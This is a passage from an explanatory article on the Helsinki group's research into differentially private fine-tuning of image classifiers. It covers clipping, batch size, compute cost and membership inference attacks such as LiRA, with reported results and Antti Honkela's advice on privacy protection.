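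Clipping also changes how much each example counts, because it multiplies each example's gradient g by a weight of min(1, C/‖g‖), where C is the clipping bound. At C = 1, gradients with norms 0.5 and 5 get weights of 1 and 0.2, while at C = 10 both get a weight of 1. Hard examples tend to have larger gradients, so a small C makes the model learn mainly from easy ones. On SUN397, a small C reduced the weight of the hardest classes much more than that of the easy ones, especially under strong privacy. A larger C improved accuracy on the hard classes and slightly reduced it on the easy ones.

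This is a problem for automatic clipping, a popular method that avoids choosing C by scaling every gradient to about the same length. That amounts to using a tiny C. Rehn and colleagues compared automatic clipping with a tuned C on ViT-Tiny. The table shows accuracy (%) averaged over classes.

| Dataset | Automatic, ε = 0.5 | Tuned, ε = 0.5 | Automatic, ε = 8 | Tuned, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
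| SUN397 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| Cassava | 60.4 | 63.7 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 84.6 | 84.7 |

Tuning the clipping bound C gains about three points on the harder datasets under strong privacy and very little elsewhere. If the search uses up privacy budget, automatic clipping may be the better choice for an easy task.

The same pattern appeared with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of FiLM's parameters, and with a text classifier, though accuracy on text differed little. But when every parameter was fine-tuned, both easy and hard tasks did best with a very large C, around 40 or more. This trains 50 to 200 times as many parameters, which makes the gradients longer. With more noise, the best C became slightly smaller, in line with the older theory.

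Tobaben and colleagues searched for the clipping bound C only between 0.2 and 10, so they may have underestimated how well All can do in the few-shot setting.

### Fixed steps or fixed epochs?

Advice on batch size depends on what the developer holds constant. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, kept the number of steps T fixed and asked how the randomness of each update depends on q, the share of the data in an average batch. With C = 1, the variance of one coordinate of the update, after dividing by q to estimate the sum over the full dataset, is

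Var(G_q)/q² + (σ/q)²,

where G_q is that coordinate of the clipped gradient sum before noise. The first term comes from picking a random batch. It is proportional to (1 − q)/q, so it falls as batches grow and vanishes when every batch contains all the data.

The second term comes from the privacy noise, and q affects it in two ways. A small batch usually leaves out any given example, which helps protect its privacy, so a smaller σ is enough. But dividing by a small q magnifies the noise. Räisä and colleagues proved that as T grows, the required σ becomes proportional to q, so the two effects cancel and σ/q stays constant. In their numerical checks with fewer steps, larger batches reduced σ/q. At a fixed number of steps, larger batches therefore give less noisy updates but take more computing. Small batches don't improve accuracy at a given level of privacy.

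Rehn and colleagues fixed the number of epochs E instead, which roughly fixes the amount of computation. Training then takes T = E·N/B steps, where B is the batch size, so doubling the batch halves the number of steps. With E fixed, the noise per step keeps falling all the way to the full batch, so the older advice to choose the smallest batch beyond which this noise hardly improves cannot be applied. The full batch gives poor accuracy even though it has the least noise per step.

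They looked instead at cumulative noise, σ√T, the standard deviation of the sum of T independent noise draws. Each example contributes about E clipped gradients over E epochs, whatever the batch size, so σ√T is the noise to compare with the total signal. Under strong privacy, σ√T was nearly constant over a wide range of batch sizes.

The result of Räisä and colleagues explains this plateau. For large T, σ is about q√T times a constant that depends only on ε and δ. The total noise, σ√T, is therefore about qT times the same constant. Since qT equals E, the total noise depends on E but not separately on the batch size. Along the plateau, a developer can take more steps with smaller batches and add almost no total noise.

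Training also needs a minimum number of steps, which on CIFAR-100 was about 20 regardless of the number of epochs. With 50,000 images and 8 epochs, full batches allow only 8 steps, while batches of 20,000 allow 8 × 50,000 / 20,000 = 20. Rehn and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that keeps cumulative noise close to its lowest value, provided that it allows enough steps. A privacy accountant can compute the noise without using the data, but the minimum number of steps differs between datasets and has to be found by experiment. When the batch size changes, the learning rate has to change too. With private Adam, the best rate often grew with the square root of the batch size.

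### The computing cost of private training

The speed of the software limits how many epochs a developer can run. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues made training faster while keeping Poisson sampling, which is what "without shortcuts" means in the title of the group's prize-winning paper. Koskela and Honkela had instead shuffled the data into equal batches in their ADADP experiments.

Opacus slowed training by a factor of 2.6 to 3.2 for vision transformers and 4 to 8 for ResNets, mostly because computing per-example gradients takes time. Storing those gradients also takes a lot of memory. A 40 GB GPU could process 268 images at once when training ViT-Base without privacy, but only 35 with Opacus.

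Ghost clipping avoids storing a separate gradient for each image. It computes the norm of each image's gradient, then runs a second backward pass with each image weighted so that its gradient is clipped. This raised the limit to 257 images, and efficient clipping methods of this kind roughly halved the slowdown from private training. The group's own JAX program came within a factor of about 1.2 of the speed of ordinary training, but part of that improvement probably comes from JAX itself, since the ordinary training ran in PyTorch. Sebastian Rodriguez told FCAI that the method can run twice as fast as standard libraries like Opacus.

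A batch of 25,000 images doesn't have to fit in memory at once, because the program can split it into pieces, add up their clipped gradients and add noise once, with the same privacy guarantee. Training time is the tighter limit, so faster software makes larger batches practical. On CIFAR-100, for example, training for 16 epochs instead of 8 allows 20 steps with batches of 40,000, rather than 10.

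Using more processors also speeds up private training. On 80 processors, it reached 69.2% of the speed that perfect scaling would give, compared with 53.3% for ordinary training. Private training scales better partly because it is slower, so the processors exchange updates less often.

### Can settings carry over from a smaller network?

In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) tune the learning rate on a narrow network and convert it for a wide one. Their method, DP-μP, scales the learning rate and clipping in each layer to keep the noise-to-signal ratio the same in both networks. With ordinary scaling, the best rate for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 fell from about 0.35 at width 256 to 0.06 at width 8,192. With DP-μP it stayed between about 0.08 and 0.13, and accuracy at the largest width was 41.8%, compared with 41.2% for a network tuned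 directly.

Wang and colleagues agree with Räisä and colleagues on batch size. When Wang's group increased σ in proportion to the batch size, they got nearly identical training curves at a fixed number of steps. They did not test a fixed number of epochs, so their results do not conflict with those of Rehn and colleagues.

The studies disagree more on clipping. Wang and colleagues use automatic clipping in every layer to avoid tuning C, but did not compare it with a tuned C. Their image experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at ε = 2. In Rehn and colleagues' comparison at the same ε, automatic clipping lost 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on SUN397, so it might do worse on harder data.

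The reported ε = 2 also excludes the privacy loss from the search on the narrow network. Wang and colleagues assume that developers will run this search privately or on public data, and they give a formula for adding its privacy loss to that of the final run. The added loss could be small. In their worked example, the narrow network needs a noise multiplier of 6.91 to imitate a wide network trained with a multiplier of about 1, so each trial adds much less privacy loss than the final run. They trained their networks from scratch, and it is unclear whether the same rules would work for fine-tuning a pretrained backbone with FiLM.

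## How much do fine-tuned models reveal about their training data?

Anyone who can query a network fine-tuned on a few images per class can often tell which images it was trained on. Tobaben and colleagues attacked a model trained without differential privacy (DP) on ten images per class. They identified 82.2% of its training images while wrongly flagging one in a thousand other images. When they trained with DP at ε = 2, the share of training images identified fell to 0.3%.

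### How the attack works

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has the example, say a patient's X-ray, and learns only whether the developer trained the model on it. That alone can be sensitive, because if a hospital trained the model only on data from cancer patients, membership reveals a diagnosis.

The simplest attacks use the model's error on an example, which tends to be lower for examples in the training set. But a model classifies easy images well even if it wasn't trained on them, so using one error threshold for all images causes many false alarms. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates for each example what the model's output would look like with and without that example in the training set.

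1. The attacker trains many "shadow models" that imitate the target, half of them with the example and half without.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker records p, its confidence in the correct label, as log(p / (1 − p)). On this scale the values roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the models that had the example and another to those that did not.
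4. The attacker queries the target and divides the first density by the second at the target's value. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker calls the example a member.

Suppose the confidence of shadow models trained with an image centres on 0.99, and that of models trained without it on 0.80. In log-odds, these are 4.6 and 1.4. If both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds and the target model's confidence is 0.98 (log-odds of 3.9), that confidence is about 18 times as likely for a model trained with the image as for one trained without it.

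The threshold sets the false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly flags. A low FPR matters because non-members usually far outnumber members. If 1,000 of 100,000 possible patients are in a dataset, an attack with a 10% FPR wrongly flags 9,900 people, so most of the people it flags are non-members even if it finds every member. An attack with a 0.1% FPR wrongly flags 99, so if it finds 300 members, about three-quarters of the people it flags are members. Average accuracy would hide this danger, so the Helsinki group reports the true positive rate (TPR), the share of members correctly flagged, at a fixed low FPR. With random guessing, the two rates are equal.

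### Measured leaks and guaranteed limits

An attack gives a lower bound on how much a model leaks, since a better attack might find more, while differential privacy gives an upper bound on what any attack can find. In FCAI's *AI's blabbing problem*, Koskela describes the guarantee as the greatest possible success rate of any attack, "now or in the future", and says that experimental attacks test whether the mathematics and code are right.

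For an (ε, δ)-DP model, the ceiling at low FPR is

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Tobaben and colleagues ran the LiRA attack with 256 shadow models against a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. With ten shots, δ was 0.001, so at ε = 2 and a 1% false positive rate (FPR), an attack can find at most 7.39 × 0.01 + 0.001, or about 7.5%, of the members under the privacy guarantee. Their attack on the FiLM model found 2.5%. At a 0.1% FPR it found 0.3%, where the limit was about 0.8%. The attack did better than guessing but found only about a third of what the guarantee allows. The true limit is probably lower, because a single (ε, δ) pair describes the protection only loosely.

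The 82.2% figure comes from the Head model. Without privacy, FiLM consistently leaked less than Head, perhaps because it generalizes better and its training images stand out less. Under DP the difference almost vanished, but the protection left the models with poor accuracy at ten shots.

### Can more data replace differential privacy?

The non-private models in the few-shot study leaked less as the number of shots grew. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, asked how far this effect goes. The paper, since revised, appeared at NeurIPS 2025. They fine-tuned the Head of a ViT-B without DP on several image datasets, ran LiRA with 256 shadow models, and found a power law:

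log(TPR − FPR) ≈ −½ log S + constant,

where S is the number of examples per class and TPR − FPR is the attacker's advantage over guessing. With a slope of −½, a hundred times as many examples cut the advantage tenfold.

They derived the same slope from a simplified model of fine-tuning. Each class has a true centre m, and its examples follow a normal distribution around m with covariance Σ. The "training" averages S examples per class, and the classifier scores a new example x by its inner product with each average. Including x in its own class average raises its score by about ⟨x, x − m⟩/S. The random choice of the other examples makes the same score vary with a standard deviation of about √(xᵀΣx/S). The attacker has to detect the shift against this variation, and the ratio of the two is

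⟨x, x − m⟩ / √(S · xᵀΣx),

which shrinks as 1/√S. An example far from its class centre has a larger ratio and is easier to detect. In this model LiRA is the best possible attack.

For the real networks, Honkela and his colleagues fitted a regression of the log advantage on the logarithms of S and the number of classes. At a 0.1% FPR, it explained 93% of the variation (R² = 0.930). Models with more classes were more vulnerable, though this effect was less regular, and the simplified model does not predict it. The regression carried over fairly well to a ResNet-50 (R² = 0.790) and to FiLM. It underestimated the leakage of networks trained from scratch, possibly because all of their weights have to be learned from the sensitive data.

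Some people can remain exposed even when the average vulnerability is low. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues measured the attack's success on each image separately, using 257 models trained on Patch Camelyon, the two-class set of tissue images. High quantiles of vulnerability fell as the amount of data grew, with slopes between −0.48 and −0.57, close to the theory. The most vulnerable image had a slope of only −0.27, so a hundred times as much data would cut the attack's advantage on that image by a factor of about 3.5.

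They then calculated how many examples a non-private model needs for its predicted leakage to fall to the upper limit set by differential privacy. At ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that limit is a true-positive rate of about 0.27%. The table gives the number of examples needed per class for a two-class task.

| ε to match | Average, 10% FPR | Average, 1% FPR | Average, 0.1% FPR | Most exposed example, 10% FPR |
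|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5,400 | 69,000 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 1,100 | 16,000 | 88,000 | 260 million |
| 1 | 160 | 2,700 | 19,000 | 7 million |

Few developers have seven million sensitive images per class. Those who have even 19,000 can usually use DP, because with that much data and a good pretrained backbone it often reduces accuracy by almost nothing. The case for skipping DP is therefore strongest when data is plentiful, which is also when skipping it improves accuracy least. This argument depends on the backbone, though. On SVHN, 500 shots still left a large gap between private and non-private accuracy.

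The larger numbers are extrapolations, and seven million may be too high because the slope for the most exposed image steepened to −0.35 once S reached 32,768. The simplified model also assumes normally distributed data, and the group has not tested heavy-tailed distributions, in which unusual examples are more common. Matching the ceiling for ε = 1 also gives weaker protection than training at ε = 1, because a real DP model would normally leak far less than its ceiling, as the few-shot attacks showed.

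### Attackers who know more

In LiRA, the attacker knows the kind of data in the training set but not the other records, whereas the DP guarantee also covers attackers who know those records. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this extra knowledge helps by comparing seven attacks on non-private models. One of them, the Inverse Hessian Attack, uses the model's weights and all the other training records to estimate how one example would have changed the result.

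LiRA was the strongest attack in most settings. On CIFAR-100 with a ViT-B Head, its TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 84% with eight images per class to 30% with 64 and 11% with 256. Attacks that save compute by training no shadow models did far worse. With 64 images per class and a 1% FPR, LiRA found 42% of members, while an attack that compares the model's loss on an image with its losses on known non-members found 2%. A developer who ran only the loss-comparison attack could easily conclude that the model was safe.

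The power law did not hold for the Inverse Hessian Attack. On Patch Camelyon with 65,536 images per class, LiRA did no better than guessing, but the Inverse Hessian Attack, which has more information, still found a median of 4% of members at 1% FPR and 1% at 0.1% FPR. That 1% is well above the 0.27% that ε = 1 would allow, even though the dataset is more than three times the size that should be enough under the power law. The results varied widely between repeats, so the exact values are uncertain, but they still show that the table above applies to only one kind of attacker.

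Bai and colleagues conclude that the choice between Head, FiLM and All has little effect on the strongest attacks, so developers can choose for accuracy. Their results on the smallest datasets don't fit this conclusion well. For a ResNet-50 with 16 CIFAR-10 images per class, LiRA's median true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate was 51% for Head, 73% for FiLM and 98% for All. There were only five runs, and the results for Head varied widely. The few-shot study also found the reverse order for Head and FiLM on CIFAR-100. Neither result seems a safe basis for choosing between Head and FiLM on privacy grounds.

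The standard analysis of DP-SGD also assumes that the adversary sees every noisy update during training. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) proved that this adversary keeps a large advantage in one pass over the data with M updates if the noise multiplier is below 1/√(2 ln M). For CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, M is 390 and the threshold is about 0.29. Below that, the adversary's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at least 44 percentage points. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit more to the assumed adversary than to DP-SGD itself, and suggest studying weaker privacy definitions.

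An attacker who can only query a finished classifier is much weaker than the one differential privacy (DP) assumes, which probably explains part of the gap between LiRA's results and the DP upper bound. A developer who relies on this gap takes the risk that an attacker will obtain the other records, the weights or the training log.

### Hiding the training settings

Standard LiRA trains its shadow models with the target model's learning rate and batch size. Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025) showed in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* that a developer cannot weaken the attack by keeping these secret.

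Their attack, KL-LiRA, trains shadow models with each of a set of candidate settings and compares the distribution of their losses with that of the target model's losses on the same images. The full attack then uses the settings that gave the closest match. Against non-private models, KL-LiRA performed almost as well as LiRA with the true settings. Tuning each shadow model for accuracy instead reached only 25% of LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR. Because of the extra search, an effective KL-LiRA attack needs about 1,000 models, compared with 256 for LiRA.

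Hiding the architecture weakened the attacks. When the shadow models used a different architecture from the target model, success at 0.1% FPR dropped by nearly 93%. However, an attacker could try several common backbones, so hiding the architecture doesn't guarantee lasting protection. DP at ε = 8 defended effectively against all three versions of LiRA, none of which came near the theoretical upper bound.

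### Does tuning leak anything extra?

Pradhan and colleagues also tested whether tuning a model's settings on the private data, a step often left out of the reported ε, makes the model easier to attack. They trained pairs of models on the same images, choosing one model's settings with those images and the other's with separate images from the same source. Tuning on separate images leaks nothing about the training images, so any extra leakage in the first model would come from tuning on the training images.

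The experiments covered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 50 or 100 shots, at ε = 1, ε = 8 and without differential privacy. The attacker saw only the final model and did not know its settings. In most cases the two models were about equally vulnerable. Three of the paired t-tests showed a significant increase in vulnerability at the 5% level, all for non-private models, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

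This suggests that tuning leaks little in ordinary use and that the formal bounds on its privacy loss are loose. It does not justify leaving that loss out of ε. The correction is conservative and can miss small effects. The tests also compared average TPRs, which could hide a few people whose records affect the choice of settings, and the guarantee has to hold for them too. Pradhan and colleagues themselves warn that failing to find evidence of leakage does not show that there is none.

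In *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, Zihang Xiang and colleagues gave the attacker more power by revealing every noisy gradient of the winning run. The attacker tried to detect one planted example, and they calculated the smallest ε consistent with its error rates. Each run satisfied ε = 1, and the general theory gave an upper bound of 1.86 for the whole search.

With an ordinary dataset and an honest choice of the best model, the measured ε was between 0.54 and 0.88, below the limit for a single run. In Xiang and colleagues' worst case, the planted example was the only training data and the attacker controlled how the search scored each model. The measured ε then rose to between 1.17 and 1.19, which is well below 1.86 but enough to make an ε of 1 for the whole search false. This case is artificial, but a DP guarantee has to cover it, so the formal ε must account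 for the search even though the practical risk looks small in both studies.

### Honkela's advice to developers

When the dataset-size paper appeared at NeurIPS, Honkela told FCAI that developers "need to use privacy-enhancing technologies such as differential privacy" to avoid exposing the people in their training data. He pointed to health care in particular. Finnish law on the secondary use of health data and the European Health Data Space rules require AI systems developed with such data to be anonymous. According to a European Data Protection Board opinion, a model counts as personal data if someone can use it to identify people in its training data.

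The attack results support Honkela most clearly for small datasets, where attacks on a non-private model can detect most members of the training set. For large datasets, his case depends on the few most exposed people and on attackers with inside knowledge. How far membership inference counts as identification in law is a separate question, since the attacker must already have the person's record.

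In FCAI's *Artificial intelligence knows you*, an opinion piece first published in February 2023, Honkela wrote that protective methods take extra effort and often reduce accuracy, and that potential users in Europe lag behind in the skills needed to apply them. He wanted customers to demand safer systems but did not expect this to be enough, because users often have little choice and people outside the market are also at risk. He compared data protection rules to electrical and fire safety rules.

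Honkela was more optimistic about accuracy in the University of Helsinki's *AI systems process private data*, saying that private training is already accurate enough for many applications. His example of a sensitive use was a model that helps staff answer chat messages and is trained on the data of mental health patients, which it must never reveal. He also sees promise in releasing artificial records that resemble real ones. In *Synthetic data can protect privacy*, from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, he said that such data can be completely anonymous "at its best".
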